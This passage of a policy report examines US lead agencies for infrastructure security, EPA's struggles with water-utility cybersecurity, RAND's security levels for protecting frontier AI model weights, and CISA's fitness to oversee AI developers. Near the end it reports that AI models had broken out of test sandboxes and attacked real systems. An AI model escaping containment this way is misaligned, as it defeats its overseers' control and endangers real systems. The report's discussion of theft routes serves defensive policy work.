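CISA may also have less capacity for this work than it did in 2024. DiMolfetta reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026) that the agency is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has scheduled a yearlong review of its capabilities. Mary Ellen Callahan argues in a Federal News Network opinion piece, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), that the government needs to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

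### From companies that use AI to companies that build it

The 2024 audit concerned the use of AI by utilities, banks, hospitals and other infrastructure companies. Protecting an AI developer from theft is a different problem, and CISA's three categories fit it poorly. A water utility would be affected by the theft only if someone later used the stolen model to attack it. An assessment of the water sector would then record an attack using AI, but the developer's weak security, which made the attack possible, might not be recorded anywhere.

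The method applies to AI developers much better than the categories do. GAO's definition of impact includes the harm from "unauthorized disclosure of information," which covers the theft of model weights. A lead agency could list the ways an attacker might get into a developer's systems, such as bribing an employee or compromising a supplier, and estimate how likely each is to succeed and how much a given defense would help. Like the water utility in the example, a developer with a limited security budget needs these risks ranked.

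Some of the agencies' difficulties would be smaller for an agency assessing frontier AI developers. The agencies had to survey AI across whole sectors, some with thousands of companies, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and an agency could study each one. But estimating likelihood would probably be harder, because the chance that a foreign intelligence service steals a model depends on that service's skill and intentions, which it hides, and there are few known cases to learn from. The harm from a theft depends on what the model can do, so the agency would have to revise its estimate with each major release, and even the annual cycle in Executive Order 14110 would be too slow.

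The agencies' reliance on the template is the most worrying part of their record when choosing a lead agency for AI developers. That agency would have to design much of its own assessment, because nobody has decades of experience protecting model weights. The audit is only modest evidence that the agencies couldn't do this. Officials given a template and 90 days will usually follow the template, and GAO did not test what the agencies' staff could have produced with more time. But at least one agency did cover likelihood under the same deadline, with the same incomplete template.

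## Water: a lead agency short of money and legal power

EPA, the lead agency for water, did better than most of its counterparts in GAO's cross-sector audits. But water systems are very hard to protect, and EPA has little money and uncertain legal power to require anything of them. In July 2026 attackers targeted water systems in at least 12 states.

### About $70 per water system

The sector has more than 153,000 drinking water systems and about 16,500 wastewater systems, most of them small. According to GAO's August 2024 audit of EPA's cybersecurity work, about 80 percent of community water systems serve only 8 percent of the population. A single operator may run several small systems spread over a large area, so utilities have connected pumps and valves to the internet to control them remotely, which also gives attackers a way in.

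For fiscal 2023, Congress gave EPA $11.8 million for all its duties as a lead agency, or about $70 per water system. In its budgets for 2023 and 2024, EPA asked for about $4 million and six more employees for cybersecurity. It also asked three years in a row for $25 million for direct grants to utilities. In 2024, it asked for $19.6 million for cybersecurity programs and incident response. Congress had funded none of these requests by the time of the audit. EPA did create a cybersecurity branch by moving money within its water security program.

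EPA's direct help reached few utilities. By March 2024 its contractor had assessed the cybersecurity of 191 systems, roughly one in 900, although people from more than 3,000 systems had attended its training. Water systems also made only 24 requests for help through EPA's online form in the 17 months to February 2024, so a larger budget might not have reached the utilities that needed it most.

The utilities are also short of money. They have to meet legal standards for clean water, while most cybersecurity work is voluntary and tends to lose out on funding. Much of their control equipment predates modern security software, and many small utilities can't afford to replace it.

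### What the law already required

EPA regulates drinking water, so it has more legal power than a purely advisory agency. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires each community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, including cyberattacks, and to write an emergency response plan. More than 10,000 systems must do this and certify to EPA that they have.

The Act does not require EPA to review the assessments, or utilities to carry out their plans. It also leaves out smaller drinking water systems, and federal law places no comparable duty on wastewater plants.

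Many utilities did not do even this much. EPA reported in May 2024 that over 70 percent of the systems it had inspected were violating the 2018 requirements. Its inspectors found unchanged default passwords, single logins shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access. These are basic failures, though the inspected systems may not be typical.

In 2014, EPA told President Obama that it had the authority to set cybersecurity requirements for both drinking water and wastewater, but that it would rely on voluntary methods and could reconsider if those failed. EPA needed data to judge whether they had failed, but when GAO recommended in 2015 that it develop measures of progress, water associations and utilities opposed even voluntary data collection. EPA officials said in December 2023 that they had no viable way to get the data.

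### The inspection rule of 2023

In March 2023, EPA tried to use existing state inspections to assess the cybersecurity of water systems. All but one of the states enforce federal drinking water law on EPA's behalf, and they periodically conduct inspections, called sanitary surveys, to check that each system's equipment and operations can produce safe water. EPA told states in a memorandum on March 3 that regulations already required them to evaluate the cybersecurity of the technology that runs a water system, either in the survey or through an equivalent process.

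Using sanitary surveys let EPA reach small systems that the 2018 Act leaves out, on visits that inspectors were going to make anyway. By reinterpreting an old regulation, EPA also avoided the slow process of writing a new one, which includes public notice and comment.

The legal challenge focused mainly on that shortcut. On April 17 the attorneys general of Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to review the memorandum. They argued that it was really a new rule, issued without the required public notice, according to a case summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams. Two trade groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined the challenge and added that Congress had set up a different process for water cybersecurity in the 2018 Act.

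The court paused the memorandum on July 12 at the two associations' request, according to the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators' notice *EPA’s Cybersecurity Approach on Pause Following Court Order* (ASDWA 2023). EPA withdrew the memorandum on October 11. Fox (2023), EPA's assistant administrator for water, cited the litigation in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* and encouraged states to do the checks voluntarily.

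EPA withdrew its interpretation before the court decided whether it was lawful, so the case did not settle the limits of the agency's power. In March 2024, EPA officials told GAO that the agency had no express authority over cybersecurity, but they still believed it could issue requirements through a full rulemaking.

Voluntary action by the states was uneven. Of 25 states that described their approach in October 2023, about a third had no water cybersecurity program but were considering one.

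### The industry's case against an unfunded mandate

The water associations also argued that the inspections would not have worked. In a statement on the withdrawal, AWWA (2023) said that the rule relied on state agencies that "lack expertise and resources" to oversee cybersecurity. It also warned that the public notification requirements for sanitary surveys could expose utilities' weaknesses to attackers. NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023), from the association of clean water agencies, reports that the national associations had called the approach ineffective and burdensome for utilities and states.

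They were in effect objecting to an unfunded mandate, a legal duty without the money to meet it. A state inspector with no cybersecurity training would visit a utility with no security budget and, at best, give it a list of problems it couldn't afford to fix.

The objection is partly right. An inspection can't replace a 20-year-old control system, and EPA had no grant program to pay for one. But many known weaknesses are cheap to fix. In late 2023, Iranian-affiliated hackers got into water systems through default passwords on devices exposed to the internet. An inspector with a one-page checklist could have asked about both problems. It is also hard to argue that voluntary methods were working better, because the industry had earlier refused to share data.

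The associations offered alternatives. AWWA wanted utilities to help write cybersecurity requirements under EPA's oversight, through a process similar to the electricity sector's. These requirements would also have been binding, so AWWA's dispute with EPA was more about who should write the rules, and how, than about whether to have any. The rural association supported a bill to fund more "circuit riders," experts who travel between small utilities to help them.

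### Two critical reports in 2024

GAO found in August 2024 that EPA had no risk assessment for the whole water sector and no strategy based on one. The law had required the assessment since 2021. EPA had not combined its separate studies of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Its officials wanted every water system with remote monitoring or similar technology to have a cybersecurity program, but they had not identified those systems or set any milestones. A senior CISA official said EPA had not communicated its priorities.

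GAO recommended that EPA assess the sector's risks, write a strategy, review its legal powers and seek any it lacked, and have independent experts review the software tool it gives utilities for assessing their own risks.

EPA published a risk assessment and a plan in January 2025, five months after the audit, so a lack of money was probably not the main reason it had gone without them since 2021. GAO counts the first two recommendations as implemented and the third as partially addressed. EPA had planned to finish reviewing its software tool in late 2026.

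The inspector general's office at EPA scanned the networks of 1,062 drinking water systems, which each serve at least 50,000 people and together serve 193 million (Evans 2024, *Management Implication Report*).

| Result on October 8, 2024 | Systems | People served |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-risk weaknesses | 97 | 26.6 million |
| Medium or low-risk weaknesses, with access points visible from the internet | 211 | 82.7 million |

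The passive scan examined only what was visible from outside, without trying to break in, so it could miss weaknesses inside a network. A poor score does not prove that an attacker could reach the pumps, because the scoring also covered matters such as email security. The scan also left out small utilities, which usually have less money and fewer specialists. It found that 9 percent of the country's larger systems had serious weaknesses that any outsider could look for.

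The legal review may be the most important of EPA's responses. The agency considered its powers sufficient in 2014, but in January 2025 it reported significant limits on its authority to close the gaps affecting wastewater plants and small drinking water systems, and proposed legislation. In 2026 GAO was still monitoring what EPA would do about those limits.

GAO testified to Congress in May 2026 that it was too early to tell how much EPA's work would improve the sector's security. EPA's plan depends on voluntary cooperation and on help from CISA, which might shrink. For fiscal 2027, DHS requested 42 percent less than the year before for infrastructure assessments and related work, and about 65 percent less for the CISA program that works with lead agencies and infrastructure owners.

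### The attacks of summer 2026

Federal agencies had warned water utilities about this kind of attack months in advance. On April 7, EPA (2026) announced a joint advisory with the FBI, CISA and NSA about Iranian-affiliated hackers exploiting control technology at water systems. CISA issued another advisory on July 22. It described hackers altering the logic of industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, so that a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

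A wave of attacks on water systems became public at the end of July. The hackers reached controllers over the internet and locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) reports that victims told the FBI about flooding and lost water pressure. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in July, most often through controllers attached directly to a cellular modem. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that, according to CISA, none of the attacks caused significant disruption, so the damage seems to have been local. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) says officials suspected hackers backed by Iran.

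EPA and its partners responded quickly by sharing information. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that WaterISAC, the sector's information sharing center, held a call to pass on federal intelligence, and that EPA followed with a public webinar. But WaterISAC has only about 400 members. Many small utilities have no one assigned to read such warnings, and EPA can't make a utility act on them.

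It is unclear whether the 2023 inspections would have prevented any of this. States would have had about three years to carry them out, and an inspection could have found a controller on an open cellular connection. But untrained inspectors might have missed it, and the memorandum did not cover wastewater plants.

Most of the remedies proposed since then involve resources. Federal and state lawmakers have proposed new funding (Teale, 2026, *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*). The White House has started a six-month pilot in Texas, Project Watershed 250, which will stress-test utilities and could become a national model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas*). Neither step would by itself give EPA more legal power. David Hinchman, who delivered GAO's testimony in May, discussed the attacks again in October, along with the problem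 of making different regulators' cybersecurity rules consistent (Federal News Network, 2026, *Agencies, critical infrastructure balance evolving cybersecurity risks*).

### Which weakness would carry over to AI developers

EPA lacks both resources and authority, and fixing one shortage would not fix the other. With all the money it requested, EPA could have helped more of the utilities that wanted help, but it couldn't have compelled the rest to take part. Broader authority without more staff would probably have produced something like the 2018 Act, which applies to thousands of utilities, though EPA can check compliance only by inspecting a fraction of them.

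An agency leading on frontier AI developers would have a much smaller resource problem. These companies can pay for their own security, so the agency would not need a grant program. It would also have far fewer companies to oversee. EPA's $11.8 million, divided among ten developers, would come to more than $1 million each. Six extra employees, too few to make much difference across 170,000 water systems, could get to know every frontier developer's defenses if they were excellent specialists. They would be hard to hire, because the same companies can offer them far more than a government salary.

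The unfunded mandate objection would also be much weaker, because a frontier developer could not plausibly say that it lacks the money to fix what an inspector finds. It could still object that the inspectors don't understand its systems, which was AWWA's other complaint, or that a security measure would slow its research.

A lead agency for AI developers would have almost the same lack of legal authority as EPA, and its position might be worse. EPA could at least build on the Safe Drinking Water Act and an inspection system, while being named lead agency gives no power to compel a company. Many developers would probably cooperate up to a point, because they have a strong interest of their own in protecting model weights. But there are so few companies that a single refusal could leave a large part of the risk unaddressed, and rich companies can afford long lawsuits.

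An agency that tried to stretch an older law to cover AI developers could easily repeat EPA's experience. The court paused the 2023 memorandum about four months after EPA issued it. Clear authority from Congress would take longer to get, but rules based on it would be much harder to challenge as a stretch of the law.

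## What the lead agency for AI developers would need

Judging whether a frontier AI developer could keep its model weights from a foreign intelligence service takes far more skill than finding a default password at a water utility, which an inspector can do with a checklist. An intelligence service may combine unknown software flaws, tampered hardware and bribed employees in one operation.

### What protecting a developer involves

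A developer has to protect the weights during training, storage and use. In training, thousands of chips exchange parts of the model, and engineers regularly save copies in case something fails. In storage, the developer can encrypt the weights, but it also has to guard the keys and find any forgotten copies. Use is probably the hardest stage to secure, because the chips must decrypt the weights to answer customers, usually over the internet.

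*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), is the standard reference on the subject. It is based largely on interviews with experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to extortion and armed break-ins. Eight are probably feasible for states but not for criminals. A strong defense against one kind of attack does little against the others. Encryption, for example, won't stop an engineer who has legitimate access and accepts a bribe.

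One defense is to limit how fast data can leave the hardware that holds the weights, since a frontier model's weights run to terabytes. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. If the hardware let out only 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 23 days, and the developer would have a chance to notice. Some experts told RAND that such limits were extremely useful and need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

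The chips and buildings need protection too. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the developers, has drafted requirements for the highest level of security. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), calls for chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and run only approved code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of this. Manufacturers have to design such features in before production, so developers need to ask for them years ahead. The draft also calls for shielded rooms that block stray electromagnetic signals, tests on a sample of new chips, and security terms that bind suppliers' own suppliers.

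Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of sensitivity for staff, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level. They concede that private vetting has limits and that developers may need the government's help. For example, a company can't check an applicant against intelligence files. Limits on data transfer also can't stop employees from sharing what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up report, notes that a brief conversation can give away a research insight.

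Some attackers will get in anyway, so developers also have to detect intrusions. They can log all access to the weights, look for unusual behavior and plant decoys. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A developer that relies on public reports will therefore underestimate the threat. The government can tell developers about other attacks through classified warnings, but these help only if they arrive quickly. The FBI took five months to brief one organization in GAO's 2023 audit. In that time, a thief could copy the 2-terabyte model six times, even at 1 megabyte per second.

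### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each group. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 should also have all the defenses of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | What it should withstand | Some of the defenses it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; commercial security products |
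| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for any contact with the weights; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups, which can each run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; encryption of weights in use; four independent layers |
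| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | A completely isolated network, except for models serving customers; eight independent layers |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

The levels reflect expert judgment, and nobody has tested them against real state operations. RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 defenses would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

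### How far developers are from the top

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Developers still seem to be well short of it.

*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an article in AI Frontiers, points out that outsiders can't determine any company's exact security level. It cites a Google document that described the Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 essay, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. Anthropic also limited outgoing data, but it did so through its network, whereas SL4 requires hardware limits.

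Even SL3 may overstate how secure developers are. In April 2026, according to the same essay, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. Using a model is very different from copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover suppliers too. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which even SL2 rules out.

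At least one developer, Anthropic, accepts that it needs to do more. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects that it may one day be a target of the "world's best-resourced attackers." In October 2026, it added goals for the physical security of its data centers. A month later, it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

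Six weeks is enough to tighten access rules but not to build a shielded data center or redesign a chip. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, and warns that this depends on starting the slow work now. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, argues for a national effort. A lead agency that started in 2027 would therefore probably find companies at around SL3, with two or three years of construction and procurement ahead.

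### Six tests for a lead agency

The work suggests six tests for any candidate: legal authority, money and staff, knowledge of frontier AI systems, knowledge of espionage and protective security, the trust of developers and access to their systems, and freedom from conflicting duties.

An agency has enough legal authority if it can require developers to disclose their defenses, fix serious weaknesses and report intrusions. Becoming a sector's lead does not give an agency this power. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress let the executive branch set security baselines for AI infrastructure. Without such a law, an agency could still have some influence through government contracts or by offering help that developers want.

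The lead agency would need enough money and staff to study every frontier developer closely and return after each major change. Because there are so few of these companies, this might take dozens of specialists rather than thousands. They would still need a dedicated budget to keep the work from becoming secondary to the agency's other duties.

Knowledge of frontier AI systems matters because some defenses could make a developer's work impossible. For example, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each store of the most sensitive weights inside one building and moving large amounts of data out only on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might rule out training a model across several distant data centers. An official who doesn't understand training can't tell whether a company that raises this objection is right or just wants to avoid the expense.

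Espionage is a separate field, and few people are expert in both. The agency would need staff who know how intelligence services recruit insiders, tamper with equipment and hide in networks, preferably from working against such services. RAND expects a developer's own security team to have the same experience at SL4.

The agency meets the test of trust and access if developers would show it their source code, security logs and known weaknesses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Anthropic accepts that developers should share details of their security with a designated agency on request. It has gone further with private evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports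 that they have "employee-like access" to its models. This makes close access by outsiders look practical, though access to models is different from access to the systems that guard them.

Authority over AI developers can make it harder for the lead agency to earn their trust, because a security engineer will speak more freely to an adviser than to an official who can fine the company.

Conflicting duties could distort the agency's advice. An agency that promotes the AI industry might play down a developer's weaknesses. One that buys AI models might want them delivered before they are secure. An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw might keep it secret for use in its own operations, which would leave the developer exposed to anyone else who found it.

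An agency doesn't need to do equally well on all six. Congress can fix a shortage of money in a year or two, and can grant authority by passing a law. Conflicting duties and missing expertise are harder to fix, so they should probably count for more when choosing between agencies.

### An example: judging a developer's weight storage

Suppose the White House asks the lead agency whether one developer's storage for model weights would withstand an attack by a particular foreign intelligence service. To answer, the agency would need roughly the following people and access.

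| Specialist | Question to answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure engineer | Where do copies of the weights exist? | System diagrams, storage records and the code that handles weights |
| Hardware security engineer | Do the chips isolate the weights as the manufacturer promises? | Sample chips, their built-in software and technical documents |
| Cryptographer | Could an attacker obtain the keys or get around them? | The key management system and its code |
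| Attack team with experience of intelligence agencies | Could an intruder reach the weights and remove them? | Permission to attack real systems, and an employee's login |
| Physical security inspector | Could someone break in, plant a device or pick up stray signals? | Unannounced visits to data centers and offices |
| Counterintelligence officer | Which employees or contractors could a foreign service recruit? | Access lists, vetting records and interviews |
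| Intelligence analyst | What can this service do, and is it targeting the developer? | Classified reports |

A failed test attack is weak evidence by itself that the storage is secure. Ten people working for three months put in 2.5 person-years, while the 1,000 experts in the SL5 scenario would put in 2,000 if they worked for two years. The agency can narrow this gap by giving its team a head start, such as the source code, a working login and the assumption that one layer of security has already failed. RAND recommends giving attack teams access to designs and code at SL3 and above.

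The answer would still be a judgment. For example, the agency might conclude that the storage would probably stop a routine operation but not a top-priority one, because two supposedly independent layers rely on the same login system. Even if the estimate of risk were rough, this finding would be useful because the developer could then separate the two layers.

Generalists could only confirm that the developer has a written policy on each subject, which would not answer the White House's question. Thiergart and colleagues leave approval of a secure site to the company's own security officers, so if the lead agency can't do its own assessment, there may be no independent check.

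### Pay, hiring and clearances

Any agency would struggle to recruit these specialists. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal professionals, tops out at just under $200,000 a year. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of $11 million each, or about 55 years of pay at the top of the federal scale. The comparison exaggerates the usual gap, since those shares had built up over years and many security engineers own far less. Congress has let some agencies pay cybersecurity specialists above the normal scale. But even those salaries are far below a developer's offer, so the agency would depend on people who want to do public service for a few years.

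Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit from an AI developer might have to sell valuable shares before doing any inspections.

Federal hiring has typically taken about three months, and a top secret clearance can add more than half a year. An engineer chosen in January might therefore not see classified reports until the fall. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports a UK government estimate that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months, so they could double twice while the engineer waits. The agency could shorten the delay by starting people on unclassified work, which makes up much of the work in the example above.

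Clearances also limit what the agency can tell a developer. They are generally open only to US citizens, and many AI researchers are not citizens. A warning is of little use if a few cleared executives can read it but aren't allowed to explain it to the engineers who run the network. The agency would need people who can remove anything that reveals a secret source from a warning and keep the practical advice, such as which software to patch.

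### Owning or borrowing expertise

The lead agency may not need to employ all these people itself, because it could coordinate and borrow specialists from agencies that already have them. The case for this is strong, since no agency is likely to employ everyone in the table, and competing for the same few experts would waste time and money.

The lead agency could draw on expertise from other agencies. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, cites an existing example: the Energy Department's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. *After Mythos*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collect threat information and pass it to CISA and other agencies that defend networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),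 the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would help collect it. The lead agency could also draw on expertise from outside government. The SL5 Task Force has about 100 people on its technical side, including developers' security engineers and government specialists.

But a coordinator has to know whom to ask, what to ask and whether the answer is any good. RAND's own experts disagreed about whether SL3 was enough to protect against a state. An agency with no expertise would have no basis for choosing between such opinions, and might accept whichever was cheapest to follow, or the developer's own. The lead agencies' reliance on CISA's template for their AI risk assessments is a warning. CSET thinks DHS's existing links to the sector leads make it well placed to prepare for AI emergencies, but says that both DHS and its partner agencies need more AI expertise.

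Borrowed staff may also be unavailable when the lead agency most needs them. If a foreign intelligence service attacks several targets at once, the agency that employs the best investigators will probably assign them to its own mission first.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building expertise in one place, with a stronger CAISI as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. But safety covers much more than protecting weights, and a body that is excellent at testing models may have nobody who can inspect a data center for listening devices.

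The lead agency should probably employ enough AI engineers and security specialists to plan an assessment, question the results and deal with each developer every week, and borrow people with rarer skills, such as detecting stray signals or analyzing a foreign intelligence service. The lending agencies would need to agree in writing beforehand how many people they will send and how soon. If the lead agency had to borrow its core team as well, it could arrange meetings about a developer's security but could not judge whether that security was adequate.

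## CISA as the lead agency

CISA would be the simplest choice to lead on AI developers, because it probably has the job already through the information technology sector. It also coordinates security work across all 16 sectors. But it has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025, and there is little public evidence that it has the expertise to judge a frontier developer's defenses.

### The case for CISA

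Much of the recent argument for CISA comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its paper *The Invisible Backbone*. ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and assign it a lead agency.

In its published recommendations, ARI calls for an "AI-specific" lead agency without naming one, although CyberScoop reported that the paper names CISA. ARI recommends three narrower tasks for CISA. CISA and NIST would classify AI systems by capability, use and potential harm, to help decide which organizations belong in the sector. CISA and CAISI would publish security baselines for AI data centers. Congress would tell CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of those data centers and develop enforceable standards with the companies.

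Jessica Maksimov, one of the paper's two authors, made the explicit case for CISA in an interview with CyberScoop. Maksimov said other agencies were possible but CISA made the most sense because of its statutory mission, its experience with eight sectors and its background in problems that cross sectors. Since AI will be common in finance, energy and government services, Maksimov wants an agency "already equipped to coordinate across the entire interagency."

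CISA's contacts across the government are a good reason for it to lead on harm that spreads from an AI developer to its customers. If attackers found a way to manipulate a model that banks and utilities both used, CISA would already know whom to call at the Treasury and the Energy Department. The argument is much weaker for the theft of model weights, because preventing theft depends mostly on understanding a few companies' systems in detail. CISA's contacts help with that only if some of them lead to people who have that understanding.

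ARI argues that AI should be a new sector because it meets four conditions that CISA proposed in 2021: the organizations in a sector share a common function, disrupting them would be debilitating, existing rules are inadequate, and federal coordination would bring a real benefit. But Biden administration officials decided against a space sector because space systems were already part of so many other sectors, and the same objection applies to AI.

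ARI replies that space companies already have regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. This is a good reason to give some agency authority over AI developers, but creating a new sector would not by itself grant that authority.

Creating a new sector could also take a long time. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official who worked on infrastructure policy, told CyberScoop that he expected agencies to fight over any formal lead role for AI security, partly because the Commerce and Treasury Departments have become more prominent in AI policy. He compared this to the failed effort to create a space sector, which required every agency to agree on who would be in charge of it.

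### Companies CISA may already cover

ARI's proposed sector includes model developers, data centers, chip designers and factories, the platforms that deliver AI to customers, and power and communications equipment built specifically for AI. Most of this probably falls within CISA's existing sectors.

| Part of ARI's proposed sector | Probable sector today | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers and their model weights | Information technology | CISA |
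| AI data centers | Information technology | CISA |
| Chip designers and factories | Information technology or critical manufacturing | CISA |
| Platforms that serve models to customers | Information technology | CISA |
| Communications links between data centers | Communications | CISA |
| Power plants built for data centers | Energy | Energy Department |

Being in a sector has little practical effect on a company that doesn't take part in its meetings and programs. But according to Hayden, CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors under the new council system, ANCHOR-CI. The director could therefore bring the main frontier developers into formal talks without waiting for the president to create an AI sector.

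This narrower approach would probably protect model weights better. A sector that also included chip factories, power plants and hundreds of smaller AI companies would recreate the problem CISA had in information technology, where it surveyed only a tiny part of the industry. Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators to be designated as critical infrastructure eventually. He told CyberScoop that CISA was well positioned to lead, but that AI would bring its own coordination problems.

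One benefit ARI expects from a new sector is that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents under the 2022 reporting law. If frontier developers already belong to the information technology sector, the law might cover them anyway, depending on CISA's final rule. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was still finalizing that rule in September.

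### Staff, money and leadership

More than 1,000 people, about a third of the workforce, left CISA after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials.

CISA has begun to rebuild its workforce. In the spring its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire more than 300 people. In late June the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, called the agency "about half-staffed" and promised to refill about 600 jobs. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by September 9 CISA had chosen about 250 recruits, who were waiting for security clearances. They would replace roughly a quarter of the people who left. It is unclear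 how many had started work by early December.

For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed to cut as much as $707 million and 766 jobs from CISA, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, published in May 2026. The budget probably counts posts that were already empty, because Axios describes the 766 jobs as another quarter of the staff, which implies a total of about 3,060, close to CISA's size before the losses. Abolishing those posts would not put anyone out of work, but it would prevent CISA from refilling them, which conflicts with Mullin's promise. In mid-November Congress still had to pass a government funding measure, so the size of any cut was not settled.

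CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. President Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew earlier in 2026, and Andersen has been acting director since February. On November 9 the president nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at Palantir, which sells AI systems to the military.

At a hearing ten days later, LoSapio promised senators that he would analyze the gaps left by the cuts (Matishak 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). But he avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities (Geller 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). He also denied that the Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on his nomination (DiMolfetta 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee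 after Jan. 6 remarks*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so CISA could easily start 2027 without a confirmed director.

Little public information exists about how the cuts affected CISA's work. House Democrats asked GAO in August to investigate (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Greig notes that the people who left include David Stern, the person most responsible for CISA's program for warning ransomware victims. A small team working on the security of model weights could depend just as heavily on one or two people.

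However, CISA's total headcount matters less for AI developers than for other sectors. An agency with more than 2,000 employees could find room for a few dozen specialists if its leaders made this a priority. The greater damage from the cuts is that experienced people took their contacts and knowledge with them, and that specialists with good offers elsewhere may not want to join an agency that could soon shrink again.

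### How much CISA knows about frontier AI

CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by May 2026. CISA did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies first did, although the model's ability to find software flaws is directly relevant to CISA's work. One industry source told Axios that CISA was "at the table, not in the game" in the government's response to such models. It is unclear whether CISA has since filled the post or obtained access.

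CISA's lack of access is worrying, but it is limited evidence about the agency's ability to protect a developer, because officials can use a model for months without learning how its developer stores the weights. It is stronger evidence about CISA's relationships, since a developer with something important to show the government evidently went to other agencies first.

More recent evidence is better for CISA. On October 16, 2026, CISA and the NSA led a group of agencies in publishing security guidance for frontier developers. It covers sandboxes, the isolated computer environments used to test models, and how to stop models from escaping them. Models had already broken out of sandboxes and attacked real systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance as the government's most detailed on the subject.

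Keeping a model inside a sandbox and protecting its weights from theft both require strong isolation and limits on outgoing data. But the guidance is voluntary, and it is hard to know how much of the expertise came from the NSA. Deciding whether a company has followed good general advice well enough is also harder than writing it.

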